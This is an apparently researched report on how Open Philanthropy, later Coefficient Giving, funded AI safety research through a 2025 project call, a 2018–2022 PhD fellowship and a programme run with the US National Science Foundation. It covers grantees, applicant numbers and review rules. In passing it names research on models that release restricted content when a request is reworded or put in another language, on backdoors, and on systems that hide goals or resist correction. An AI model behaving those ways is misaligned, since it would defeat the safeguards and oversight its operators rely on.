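The clearest case is a two-year grant for making AI models forget dangerous information in a way attackers can't reverse. Good Ventures' *Michigan State University — Robust AI Unlearning Techniques* attributes it to an RFP for technical AI safety research. The grant supports three professors, at Michigan State, the University of California, Santa Barbara and the University of Minnesota, along with three graduate students. Its subject was not one of the RFP's starred areas, so applicants could win funding for work outside them.

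Huan Sun's two grants are better evidence of the call reaching outsiders. *TDAI Faculty Member, Huan Sun, Attracts Funding from Open Philanthropy* (2025), an Ohio State University news item, describes them as the first projects that Open Philanthropy had supported at the university, a large public institution. The source linking them to the call is Granted AI, a grant-search site that copied another of the university's news items.

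Sun worked outside AI safety organisations and perhaps had few ties to them, but was not new to the subject. Schmidt Sciences' *Huan Sun*, a profile from a foundation that funds academic research, credits the Ohio State researcher with earlier work on attacks against language models and web agents. It also lists Sun as the leader of a project in the foundation's own AI safety programme. The profile is undated, so that funding may have come before or after Open Philanthropy's.

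If Anudeep Das's grant came from this call, he would be the best example of its openness to junior researchers. He was a graduate student working with two master's students on backdoors, a starred area, and his award was close to the bottom of the call's range. The University of Waterloo announced the grant on 29 September, which fits the call's timetable (*Anudeep Das and collaborators awarded $58,100 USD from Open Philanthropy*, 2025).

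It is less clear whether Poupart and Ganapathi's grant came through the call. It was announced on 17 December, about when one would expect news of a proposal submitted in September, but the funder could also have found the two professors in its usual way. They want to train systems that coordinate several AI agents to follow safety rules, which the systems would learn from examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. In University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), the main example is an insurance company that wants to automate its claims without leaking private data or giving out false information. These are ordinary business risks, very different from the catastrophes described in the RFP. If the grant did come through the call, the staff were willing to fund people who, at least in public, describe their work quite differently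 from the funder.

The two University of Maryland awards fund research on subjects close to the call's. Huang is studying how models that seem to obey safety rules give out restricted content when a user rewords a request or switches language, according to the university's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*. Zhang is studying how AI agents interact. He was an assistant professor when the university published *Zhang Receives Award from Open Philanthropy to Enhance Safety in Generative-AI Agents* in October 2025.

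Pierson is the most interesting possible case of someone moving towards the funder's subject. In an earlier paper she had used sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use to find patterns inside neural networks, to find features of text, such as those in restaurant reviews that predicted customers' star ratings. Open Philanthropy then paid her to extend this work to the behaviour of the most advanced AI models, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Study on Frontier Model Behavior*. It is unclear whether the grant came from this call. It dates from June 2025, which is early but possible for a call that closed in April. However, it lasts three years, and projects under the call typically lasted no more than two.

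All seven researchers or teams are outsiders by employer, but this was almost inevitable because most of the grants came to light through university announcements. Independent researchers and small non-profits have no press office to announce their grants. Some of the possible cases may also have been funded through another call that Open Philanthropy was running at the time, on testing what AI models can do.

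The sample probably covers only a small share of the grants. The five known amounts add up to $2.45 million, or 6% of the planned $40 million, and average about $490,000. At that average, the full budget would have paid for roughly 80 grants, though a few large awards to organisations would have made the number much lower.

None of the announcements describes a start-up package for a new lab, so it is not yet clear whether the most promising kind of grant for newcomers attracted anyone. There is better evidence that the call can find researchers in neighbouring subjects. Sun is a good example, and some of the other six may be similar.

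Researchers the funder already knew could still receive much more. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years for computing power for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, slightly more than the five known amounts combined. Steinhardt had helped write part of the 2021 call, and the funder had supported him in March 2022. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* mentions the 2022 support but not the RFP.

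### No second round so far

In late 2025 Coefficient Giving reported "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year, though it published no figures on demand. Its technical team had only three grantmakers, each responsible on average for more than $43 million of that year's expected grants, and they had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals. Open Philanthropy had said from the start that it could spend well over $40 million, so the shortage was evidently of people to read proposals.

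A hurried grantmaker can judge a familiar applicant faster than an unfamiliar one, so a call that attracts more outsiders than the staff can investigate may favour people the staff already know. It is impossible to tell whether that happened in 2025 without seeing the applications.

The team wanted to hire more grantmakers, partly so that it could periodically update and reopen the RFP, for longer than before and perhaps permanently. It hoped to make job offers in February 2026. The fellowships that MATS advertised with the team included work on "a future RFP". According to the advertisement, another RFP would take time because writing a single section usually requires a long literature search and conversations with many people outside the funder.

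Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have repeated the call as of September 2026. In that month's update on its AI work, it invited people to found new organisations through Project Tailwind but announced no new round for technical research projects. It also expected to keep turning down many good proposals so that it could concentrate on its most important bets.

Coefficient Giving's other calls are easy to mistake for a second round. In August 2026 Manifund marked Coefficient Giving as having open RFPs but didn't name them. One of the funder's calls open that month offered $10–30 million for work on how advances in AI affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University shared it with its researchers in *Funding Opportunity* (2026). But Coefficient Giving wouldn't fund work mainly about catastrophic risk under that call, so most 2025 applicants couldn't have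 used it to fund the same research.

The funder had also closed its call on AI governance on 25 January 2026. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for that programme, the staff explained that they wanted to spend more time looking for gaps in the field themselves. In a May 2026 post, *AI Safety Is Extremely Bottlenecked on Grantmakers*, staff also wrote about closing an RFP, almost certainly the governance one, to make time for headhunting. By then the deadline for the technical call had passed, and the staff had not reopened it.

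## The PhD fellowship, 2018 to 2022

Open Philanthropy was using an open call to choose people three years before its 2021 call for alignment projects. The Open Phil AI Fellowship paid for doctorates in AI and machine learning, and five classes of students won it between 2018 and 2022. Most of its applicant numbers are public, which is unusual for the funder's AI safety calls.

### Choosing people instead of projects

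Every year until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, each fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition and fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice to graduate students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. A new student could therefore get five years of support and a fourth-year student two. Students in any country could apply. In 2021 Open Philanthropy added that it might renew support after the fifth year, and it welcomed students who already had funding but liked the fellowship's mission and community.

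Applicants to a project call must know what they want to study, and how it bears on the funder's problem, before they get any money. The fellowship let students work this out after they were funded. Open Philanthropy chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of their research. It then gave them a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, discuss it with like-minded students and professors, and act on their conclusions.

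This arrangement suited students who had worked on other subjects. Only the fourth criterion concerned the problem the funder wanted to address, and a student could meet it by being interested in the problem, without having already worked on it. She could then learn the field while the fellowship funded her.

The staff had less evidence for judging fellowship applicants than for judging research proposals. Reviewers can check whether a five-page research plan makes sense even if they have never heard of its author. To judge the promise of someone starting a PhD, they have to rely on grades, early papers and letters from professors, which favours students at famous universities. The funder also risked supporting fellows who did excellent research for five years, within the mandate, without ever working on the dangers that worried the funder.

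Staff gave applicants some idea of what they hoped for. In its guidance, Open Philanthropy listed example topics "centered around" alignment, most of them in three categories:

- reward learning, or training systems to pursue goals too complicated for anyone to write down
- reliability, or making systems behave as intended on inputs unlike those they trained on, including inputs that an attacker has designed
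- interpretability.

The staff had collected these topics from their technical advisers, who were machine learning researchers at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford, and from other researchers interested in alignment. They encouraged applications on other topics too. They also warned that their reading lists over-represented papers by people they had talked to, which shows how a funder's contacts can shape even an open call.

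### Applicants and awards

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Acceptance rate (arithmetic) | Total awarded | Average per fellow (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | over 180 | 7 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | over 175 | 8 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | over 380 | 10 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 397 | 4 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
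| 2022 | not given | 11 | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

Open Philanthropy counted over 175 applications for the 2019 class and over 380 for the 2020 class, but the number of awards hardly changed. Over the first four classes, staff accepted 29 of more than 1,130 applicants, or about 2.6%. By comparison, the 2026 grantmaking.ai round funded just under 6%.

The figures for 2021 are uncertain. Open Philanthropy lists a total of $1 million for four fellows but shows five profiles. An older entry from Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1.3 million, which would make the acceptance rate 1.3%. Probably one student gave up the fellowship and the staff corrected the total without removing the profile, so it isn't clear who left. Open Philanthropy also changed the 2018 total, which it first put at $1,135,000 for the same seven people. It had warned that its totals were estimates because tuition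 and exchange rates would change.

Cost-sharing explains the low average for 2022. Five of that year's eleven fellows also held a Vitalik Buterin Fellowship from the Future of Life Institute, which split their costs equally with Open Philanthropy. If the published total includes only Open Philanthropy's half of those costs, the fellows it funded alone cost about $216,000 each, close to the average for 2020.

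The funder never divided the applicants by background, so the success rate for outsiders is unknown.

### How students heard of it

University offices and academic mailing lists sent the call for applications to people who had no reason to read the AI safety community's forums. Rutgers GradFund, which helps Rutgers graduate students find funding, listed the fellowship in its database of awards. According to the Santa Barbara notice, students could work on any topic within AI.

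On 15 October 2021 Asya Bergal announced the last known round on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list and especially encouraged women and minorities to apply. She described the fellowship as one for students interested in AI's long-term, large-scale impacts, and didn't mention catastrophe, alignment or effective altruism. A student who had never heard of AI safety could easily have thought the money was meant for her.

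She would have had to hurry, though, because applications closed on 29 October, two weeks after the message, and letters of recommendation were due a week later. The project call that Bergal posted on LessWrong that same month gave applicants 81 days. A year earlier, the Santa Barbara notice had given even less warning, appearing on 15 October with a deadline of 26 October. Someone who already knew that the fellowship opened every autumn could prepare over the summer.

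Bergal had close ties to the effective altruism community. In her forum profile, under the username abergal, she describes herself as an Open Philanthropy programme associate who spends half her time on AI and half on building that community, and as chair of the Long-Term Future Fund. The profile is undated, so she may not have held all these roles in 2021. The Women in Machine Learning message nevertheless shows that staff with close ties to the community looked for applicants outside it.

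### Olsson's comment

The funder's staff didn't think of most fellows as AI safety researchers, as one of them explained in an undated exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum.

A user called anon a had proposed that funders offer up to three scholarships a year to PhD students working on AI safety. The user argued that funders already supported particular groups of early-career safety researchers, such as Open Philanthropy's fellows. The world's safety-minded PhD students must be stronger in total than any one group among them, and not much weaker on average, so if the small groups deserved money, the wider pool did too.

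The reply came from Catherine, who said she worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI programme. She was almost certainly Catherine Olsson, one of the two investigators for the 2020 class. She wrote that the fellows "are mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". She also rejected the inference from the small groups to the large pool. A large pool may contain a strong small group and still be much weaker on average, so the proposal needed separate evidence about the rest of the pool. The proposer conceded that the fellowship must then have "quite different" reasons behind it, and left it out of the argument.

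Olsson didn't give those reasons, and said she wasn't making the full case for the programme. But another Open Philanthropy grant supports her description. In 2018 the funder also gave about $159,000 over two years to two AI researchers for their degrees, as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". Daniel Dewey investigated both this grant and the first class of fellows. So the funder had a separate, much smaller route for students who already shared its aims, and could use the fellowship to interest strong students who didn't yet work on AI safety.

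### The classes under the three tests

The employer test is useless here because nearly all the fellows were students, and hardly any students work for a community organisation. The funder's short published profiles of each fellow give a rough idea of who was an outsider by subject or by ties.

For the subject test, the narrow count below includes fellows whose profiles describe work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, for example by learning human values or preferences. The broad count adds anyone whose profile mentions reliability, robustness, safety or interpretability. The last column counts fellows with a documented tie of their own to the community. All five 2021 profiles are included.

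| Class | Profiles | Narrow count | Broad count | Own earlier ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 3 | none found |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 6 | none found |
| 2020 | 10 | 2 | 5 | none found |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 3 | none found |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 4 |

Under the narrow definition of AI safety, every fellow in the first class was an outsider by subject. The class included Noam Brown, who had built the first AI to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier, who studied how people acquire language. The 2019 class had one fellow who worked on safety under this definition, Smitha Milli, who wanted machine learning systems to be more "value-aligned". The share of fellows working on safety then rose to 20% in 2020, 40% in 2021 and 73% in 2022.

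These counts are crude. They miss Ethan Perez of the 2020 class, whose profile describes algorithms that might one day answer questions people can't. That is close to the alignment problem of supervising work too hard for a person to judge. The profiles also date from the time of the award, and students may have chosen their words to suit the funder. By 2022, "alignment" had become a more familiar word. Zhijing Jin's profile that year uses the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", both in quotation marks, for research on language models and causal inference that she could have described without them. So part of the rise is probably a change in vocabulary.

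The change in ties is harder to explain away. At least four of the 2022 fellows had links of their own to the community:

- Adam Gleave was in the fifth year of his PhD and had already helped to give away the community's money. The Long-Term Future Fund published his reports on grants it made in May 2021, a year before his class.
- Cynthia Chen and Lauro Langosco had been interns at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.
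- Erik Jenner had done research with the same centre.

Two others had ties through their supervisors. Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, and Anca Dragan supervised Cassidy Laidlaw. David Krueger, who had two grants from the community's funders, supervised Usman Anwar. The Future of Life Institute co-funded two of the remaining students, which brings the total with ties to eight of eleven. Only Maksym Andriushchenko, Qian Huang and Daniel Kunin were likely outsiders by this measure.

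In earlier classes, most of the visible ties were through supervisors. Dragan also supervised Milli. Jacob Steinhardt, whose Berkeley lab the funder's guidance lists among the groups working on alignment, supervised two fellows in 2020 and one in 2021. Gauthier had spent time at OpenAI, which might count as a tie. A fuller search would surely find more, so the early classes may have been somewhat closer to the community than they look.

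The partnership with the institute explains much of the jump in 2022. All five co-funded students are in the narrow count. Of the other six fellows, three are in it, or 50%, which is only a little above the 2021 share. The field had also grown, so more strong applicants may have come from inside it. Without applicant data, there is no way to tell whether the staff's preferences had also changed.

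By another measure, the fellows were insiders. Of the 41 students with profiles, 27 were at Berkeley, Stanford or MIT. Although the fellowship was open to every country, all 41 were studying in the United States, Canada, Britain, Switzerland or Germany. Moritz Hardt of Berkeley supervised four fellows across three consecutive classes. Perhaps the best students go to the best-known departments, or perhaps fellows told their labmates to apply. Either way, in its early years the funder reached beyond the small AI safety network largely by drawing on another network, the leading machine learning departments.

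### What fellows did afterwards

No one seems to have published a follow-up of all the fellows, so the evidence comes from individual careers, and those of famous fellows are the easiest to trace.

Several fellows went on to work in AI safety. Dan Hendrycks (2020 class) co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Gleave co-founded FAR.AI. Perez joined Anthropic to do alignment research, and Collin Burns (2021 class) joined OpenAI to do the same. These are substantial results for a programme that cost about $8.7 million over five classes, roughly half as much as the 2021 project call.

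The fellowship supported the work of Hendrycks, Burns and Gleave, but they had probably chosen AI safety before it began. By the time they won it, Hendrycks was trying to measure how well models align with human values, Burns wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy, and Gleave had nearly finished his PhD.

A fellow who started far from the funder's problem and moved towards it would be better evidence. Alex Tamkin may be one. His 2020 profile is about how machines learn without labelled examples, and he later joined Anthropic, where he studied how people use its models. But Anthropic hires many machine learning researchers and might have hired him anyway. Ruth Fong, from the first class, was still working on interpretability when she received a grant from the 2021 project call. Chris Maddison, also from the first class, was supervising students at the University of Toronto by 2020, including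 Dami Choi, who became a fellow that year.

Other fellows used their freedom in ways the funder may not have wanted. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Brown joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before answering. Both helped make AI more capable. They may have thought this was the best way to improve how AI turns out, which their mandate allowed, but many people who worry about catastrophic risk would disagree.

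The most useful comparison would be between the fellows and the students who narrowly missed selection. If a similar share of both groups later worked on AI safety, the fellowship mainly picked people who were already going to do so. Open Philanthropy turned away more than 1,100 applicants in the first four rounds, so it may well have the names for such a study, but it doesn't appear to have published one.

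### The end of the programme

The fellowship appears to have ended with the 2022 class, the last one on a list that was still on Open Philanthropy's website in July 2025. The calls in 2019, 2020 and 2021 all had October deadlines, so a 2023 class would have needed a call in autumn 2022, and there is no record of one. Some students kept their funding well past 2022. Laidlaw deferred his fellowship until 2023, and students who began their PhDs in 2022 could have had support into 2027.

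The funder seems never to have announced the end of the PhD fellowship or given a reason for it. It was more open about another programme for people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy's *The Century Fellowship* gives the date applications closed, 14 September 2023, and refers readers to a note on the closure.

One plausible explanation is that Open Philanthropy left PhD students to its partner, the Future of Life Institute. *The Vitalik Buterin Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is open for applications!* (Chen, 2022) invited applications for the institute's 2023 awards on 14 October 2022, about when Open Philanthropy's own call would have been due. Chen was presumably the Cynthia Chen who had just become an Open Phil fellow. Alternatively, project grants may have made the fellowship less necessary, since professors can use them to pay students. The only evidence for either explanation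 is timing.

The Future of Life Institute's fellowship, if it was meant as a replacement, was narrower. It is for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, or who are already doing a PhD and have no other way to pay for such work. Students like Brown or Gauthier in 2018 would have had to commit to the subject before applying. The institute is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme.

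## The programme run with the US National Science Foundation

In 2023 Open Philanthropy helped to pay for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an open call in which the National Science Foundation (NSF) chose the winners. The NSF is a government agency that funds basic research at American universities. The programme offered $20 million over two rounds for research on the safety of systems that learn from data, such as self-driving cars and medical software.

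The deal took a year to negotiate, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the LessWrong post that announced it to the AI safety community. Some NSF staff were already interested in the subject. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* lists the agenda for a meeting on safe AI in September 2022, five months before the call. Pavithra Prabhakar, who presented the meeting's goals, later became one of the call's four programme directors.

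### Who could apply

NSF published the call on 27 February 2023 as solicitation 23-562, with deadlines on 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. Applicants had 88 days before the first deadline, about as long as in the 2021 call for alignment projects, and almost eleven months before the second, which was long enough for people who don't follow AI safety to hear about the call.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) limited applications to American institutions, including accredited universities, community colleges and non-profits such as independent research laboratories. Companies, foreign universities and people working alone could not apply. Four of the 24 people on the latest list from the 2021 call work in Canada, Israel or Britain, so they would have been ineligible. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked why applicants had to be in the United States, and nobody seems to have answered.

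Applicants had to submit a full proposal from the start, with a project description of up to 15 pages, a data management plan and a list of everyone involved. That is much more work than the 300-word first application Open Philanthropy asked for in 2025, but a professor who already applies to NSF knows the format and has a university office to help. Universities could also charge their usual overhead.

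Several rules limited the advantages of insiders. Each researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and take part in at most two awards. Employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures couldn't contribute to a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF also printed the phone numbers and email addresses of the four programme directors, so applicants could ask questions without knowing anyone at the agency.

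Applicants chose between two classes of award:

| Term | Foundation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Up to $800,000 | $800,001 to $1.5 million |
| Duration | Up to 3 years | Up to 4 years |
| Awards per deadline | Up to 5 | Up to 4 |
| Experiment on an actual learning system | Not compulsory | Compulsory |

Five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at the maximum budget come to exactly $10 million, which was NSF's planned spending for each round.

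### The evidence applicants had to promise

Each project description needed four sections with fixed headings. If one was missing, NSF would return the proposal without review.

- **Components:** the parts of the system and why they suit it.
- **Rationale:** what safety means for the whole system, in plain language but precisely enough to measure or prove, and why it matters.
- **Safety Plan:** the conditions under which the system is supposed to be safe, and a method, at least partly automated, for checking how far it is.
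- **Validation:** how the researchers would test that method through simulation, prototypes and work with actual systems.

A hypothetical proposal might concern a delivery drone. The components would include the neural network that interprets the camera images. The rationale might be that the drone must never come within two metres of a person. The safety plan would state the wind speeds and lighting the researchers assume, and describe software that checks the two-metre rule. For validation, they would fly the drone in a simulator and then in a test hall.

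Those sections are much harder to fill in for a language model that might be pursuing a hidden goal, because there is no agreed way to measure that and it isn't obvious what a realistic test would be. NSF did leave room for such work. It counted "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the alignment problem, among the failures it wanted to prevent, and it invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models. But engineers who already wrote down safety limits for machines had a clear advantage.

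NSF also ruled out research on securing learning systems against adversaries, so many of the proposals Open Philanthropy most wanted in 2025 would have been out of scope.

NSF also wouldn't fund projects that improve safety mainly as a side effect of better scores on standard measures, such as accuracy. This exclusion caused an argument in the AI safety community. According to the LessWrong post, it ruled out research that does a lot to make AI more capable. A commenter objected that someone could still propose work that gives a model a better understanding of its own situation, or tools that turn out to be more useful for building powerful systems than for making them safe. The commenter seems to be right, because the rule concerns how a project makes systems safer and doesn't mention its other effects.

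### Who paid and who chose

In April 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for NSF to pass on to researchers, a quarter of the programme's $20 million budget. The solicitation lists both Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as partners but doesn't divide the budget between them and NSF. Good Ventures pays for most of what Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5 million was probably their joint contribution, which would leave $15 million for NSF.

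NSF ran the review and made the decisions, while its two funding partners could "only observe". They could see the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. NSF would later send them information from grantees' reports.

NSF's review went through several people:

1. A programme officer recruited outside experts, usually three to ten, who worked separately or met as a panel. Applicants could suggest reviewers or name people they wanted to avoid.
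2. The reviewers judged whether the project would advance knowledge and benefit society, which NSF asks about every proposal, and then assessed the four safety sections.
3. The programme officer weighed their advice and made a recommendation to a division director.
4. If the director approved, NSF's grants office checked the finances and issued the award.

An unknown applicant had to persuade more people at NSF than at Coefficient Giving, where two people now approve a typical grant. But NSF's reviewers were less likely to have heard about any of the applicants from friends in the AI safety community. Rejected applicants also received the full text of their reviews. NSF aimed to decide within six months. If it met that target, someone rejected in the first round would have about seven weeks to improve a proposal before the January deadline.

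Reviewers had to be experts in the proposals' fields, so a control theorist's proposal would go mostly to people who could tell whether it was good control theory. Unlike Open Philanthropy in 2021, NSF didn't ask whether the work would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

Access to the proposals may itself have been useful to Open Philanthropy. Its staff could read about researchers they had never met and later approach some of those whom NSF turned down, though there is no public sign that they did.

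### One set of awards under two dates

The first round funded 11 projects for a total of $10.9 million, slightly more than the nine awards and $10 million that NSF had planned. The average award was about $990,000.

*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reported these awards on 12 December 2023, with the same total and number of projects. Some accounts date them to June 2024, probably because *NSF Selects Research Projects to Develop Secure AI Technologies* (Cooper, 2024), a trade news item, described the same projects on 28 June that year. Counting these as a second batch would give 22 projects and $21.8 million, more than the programme's whole budget.

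The second round did take place, with about $9.1 million left if NSF kept to its budget. Four projects can be traced, and two have published amounts. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports $800,000 for two professors at the University of Illinois, the maximum for a Foundation project. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* records $1,499,417, $583 below the Synergy limit. The other two, at Purdue and at Cornell with Georgia Tech, appear on CPS-VO, a website for researchers on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by computers).

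### What the projects study

The table sorts the 15 projects using NSF's summaries of the first round and the public descriptions of the four later ones.

| Institutions | Round | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots, vehicles and control** | | |
| Princeton | 1 | Monitoring robots and self-driving cars, and intervening |
| Virginia Tech, Berkeley | 1 | Power systems during rare events |
| Pennsylvania | 1 | Reinforcement learning with safety guarantees |
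| Illinois, South Carolina | 1 | Autonomous systems that meet unknown obstacles |
| Pennsylvania, Berkeley | 1 | Linking a system's design to its later operation |
| Virginia | 1 | Stress tests for self-driving software |
| Nebraska, Augusta | 1 | Verifying the safety of autonomous systems |
| Purdue | 2 | Testing and repairing self-driving software |
| Cornell, Georgia Tech | 2 | Control theory for learning systems |
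| New Hampshire | 2 | Robots that help older people live at home |
| **General machine learning** | | |
| Wisconsin | 1 | Detecting data unlike the training data |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 1 | Safer reinforcement learning |
| **Language models and other generative AI** | | |
| Harvard | 1 | Theory of generative AI safety |
| UCLA, Illinois | 1 | Safety constraints on AI that generates sequences |
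| Illinois | 2 | Detecting and reducing unsafe output from language models |

Ten of the 15 projects are about physical machines or their control, and three are about generative AI. A few could be classified differently. Pennsylvania's reinforcement learning project, for instance, might count as general machine learning, although Mallon reports that a member of the university's robotics laboratory contributed to it. The second round may also look different once someone lists all of it. But the overall picture is probably right, because *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of the grantees, describes most grantees as coming from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification).

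The other Pennsylvania project, led by Nikolai Matni with George Pappas, shows how these researchers think about safety. They first train a robot on as many foreseeable problems as possible. Then they deploy it, watch for situations unlike anything in its training, and use what they learn to improve the next design. They plan to test this on a four-legged robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. They also want a theory of how much more useful the data is when a robot slips on oil than when it walks across a flat floor.

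Matni told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots", as long as the robot eventually succeeds. That is sensible for robots, but a method that improves through repeated failure is less help with the failures that worried Open Philanthropy, which would be so large that nobody could learn from them and try again. The same researchers' work on recognising unfamiliar situations might still be useful for more dangerous systems.

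Harvard's project is probably the closest to the funder's concerns. It aims for mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT will behave as intended and, according to its title, covers both the near and the long term. The UCLA project's stated goals include aligning AI with human values, preventing bias and building public trust.

Han Zhao and Tong Zhang's second-round project at Illinois has a component called "alignment safety", with the fairly modest aim of making a model's answers serve the user's objectives and, in particular, avoid false or misleading information. They also plan to measure whether a model recognises unfamiliar situations and whether it answers similar questions consistently. People often have to label unsafe answers by hand, which is slow and depends on who does the labelling. The two professors hope to calculate safety scores automatically from the model's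 output. None of the three summaries mentions AI systems that hide their goals or resist correction, though a short summary can leave a lot out.

### The investigators under the three tests

All the known grantees work at universities or their research institutes, so they all count as outsiders if judged by employer. The programme's rules made this likely but didn't guarantee it, because an American non-profit laboratory in the AI safety community could perhaps have applied too.

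Public pages name 12 investigators on seven of the projects. None of the 12 appears in any version of Open Philanthropy's list of recipients from the 2021 call. This only partly checks their ties to the AI safety community, since they might have had other grants or belonged to groups in it. But most come from fields with few visible links to the community, and most are probably outsiders by this test.

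Several grantees, however, were NSF insiders. CPS-VO's biographies show that Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech and Tianyi Zhang of Purdue had already won the agency's CAREER award. Some also knew each other. Tucker reports for the University of Illinois that Naira Hovakimyan of Illinois shares her project with Xiaofeng Wang of South Carolina, a former postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory.

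The programme reaches a wider range of universities than Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowship. Its 11 first-round projects involve 15 institutions, including Nebraska, Augusta and South Carolina. Berkeley is involved in two of the projects, and Stanford and MIT in none. Most of Open Philanthropy's PhD fellows were at those three universities.

Whether these researchers were outsiders to the subject depends almost entirely on how one defines it. Vamvoudakis lists "safe/assured autonomy" among his specialities, so he had already worked on the safety of learning machines. If the subject is AI systems that act against their designers' intentions, he and most of the others were outsiders when they applied, and there is little sign in their projects that they have moved towards it.

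His project with Andreas Malikopoulos of Cornell shows how little an applicant may need to change. The abstract in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from NSF's solicitation about the limits of testing a system on a fixed set of examples. It also adopts NSF's aim of systems whose safety "is ensured with high levels of confidence". The project uses control theory, formal methods and the study of groups of autonomous machines. In slides of the same title, Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis (2025) plan tests with robotic cars in a miniature city and with a virtual-reality driving simulator. The research is legitimate and well within the rules, but the abstract isn't evidence that the call changed what they study.

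### What Open Philanthropy gained and gave up

The best argument for the arrangement is that Open Philanthropy could hardly have reached these people by itself. Control theorists have their own conferences and funders, and a philanthropist's post on LessWrong wouldn't reach many of them. Professors also value NSF's backing because their departments do. Hovakimyan called her award "very prestigious", and NSF's director at the time, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said the programme was a signal to researchers that the agency considered safety paramount.

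NSF also read the proposals, which Open Philanthropy never had enough staff to do on this scale. It tried to keep grantees in the field by requiring them to attend an annual meeting, to which they could bring their students. Zhao and Zhang intend to apply for more NSF money when their grant ends, and planned to use their results in two existing courses and a new graduate course on trustworthy AI.

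Some members of the AI safety community had opposed NSF funding for the field before the programme existed. In early 2022, when a different NSF programme was looking for topics, they argued that the field already had more money than good applicants. They also said that government grants were slow, and that reviewers with impressive credentials might not understand the problem and so might fund academics in neighbouring fields who relabelled their existing research as safety. One critic reported that people who had taken government grants regretted it because the grants had distorted their research. Supporters replied that official funding would make the subject respectable, and that bringing in many more able people would justify some wasted money.

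The critics seem at least partly right about the risk of relabelling, but they may have been wrong to blame the reviewers. NSF's rules required precise guarantees and realistic tests and excluded work on adversaries, and Open Philanthropy presumably knew this when it agreed to pay. A panel of alignment researchers applying the same rules might well have chosen a lot of robotics too, but it's impossible to tell without the rejected proposals. Potomac Officers Club's *NSF Pursuing AI-Based Safe Learning-Enabled Systems Research* quotes Michael Littman, a division director at NSF, on "some really fantastic proposals", but neither it nor NSF's announcement gives their number.

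If NSF put in $15 million that would otherwise have gone to unrelated subjects, Open Philanthropy's $5 million led to $20 million of research funding, or $4 for every $1 it gave. As a rough estimate, this was better than spending the $5 million on its own grants if more than a quarter of the research was as useful for its purposes as the work those grants would have funded.

| What counts as useful | First-round projects | Share |
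|---|---|---|
| Generative AI only | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Generative AI and general machine learning | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| All 11 projects | 11 of 11 | 100% |

These shares treat all projects as equally large. Open Philanthropy lost on the narrowest view and gained on the other two. It could have defended a fairly broad view, since its fellowship guidance had listed reliability on unfamiliar inputs as a topic connected with alignment, and several of the robotics projects study this. The $4 figure is probably too generous, because NSF was already holding workshops on safe AI in 2022 and might have funded some of this research anyway.

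Open Philanthropy has also delegated selection to FAR.AI, a non-profit that, unlike the NSF, specialises in AI safety. It gave FAR.AI $12 million to distribute to academics and independent researchers. According to FAR.AI's *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, the organisation could consider only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had too few staff to evaluate more, though it planned public calls. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, to study how to explain the decisions of AI systems that play chess or Go better than any person. That topic is much closer to Open Philanthropy's concerns than self-driving cars are. But FAR.AI could not consider researchers whom no nominator knew, so the NSF programme was the better option for them.

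### After the two rounds

NSF has archived the programme, which it had planned for only two fiscal years, but the research it funded continues. The Purdue and Georgia Tech awards run until September 2027, and a four-year award from the second round could last into 2028.

The grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. The host, the ASSET Center, announced the meeting in *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* as an invitation-only event intended partly "to broaden the scope of SLES" (the programme's abbreviation). The organisers invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to join the control theorists. Greg Durrett, who had won funding in the 2021 call, was one of the discussion leaders.

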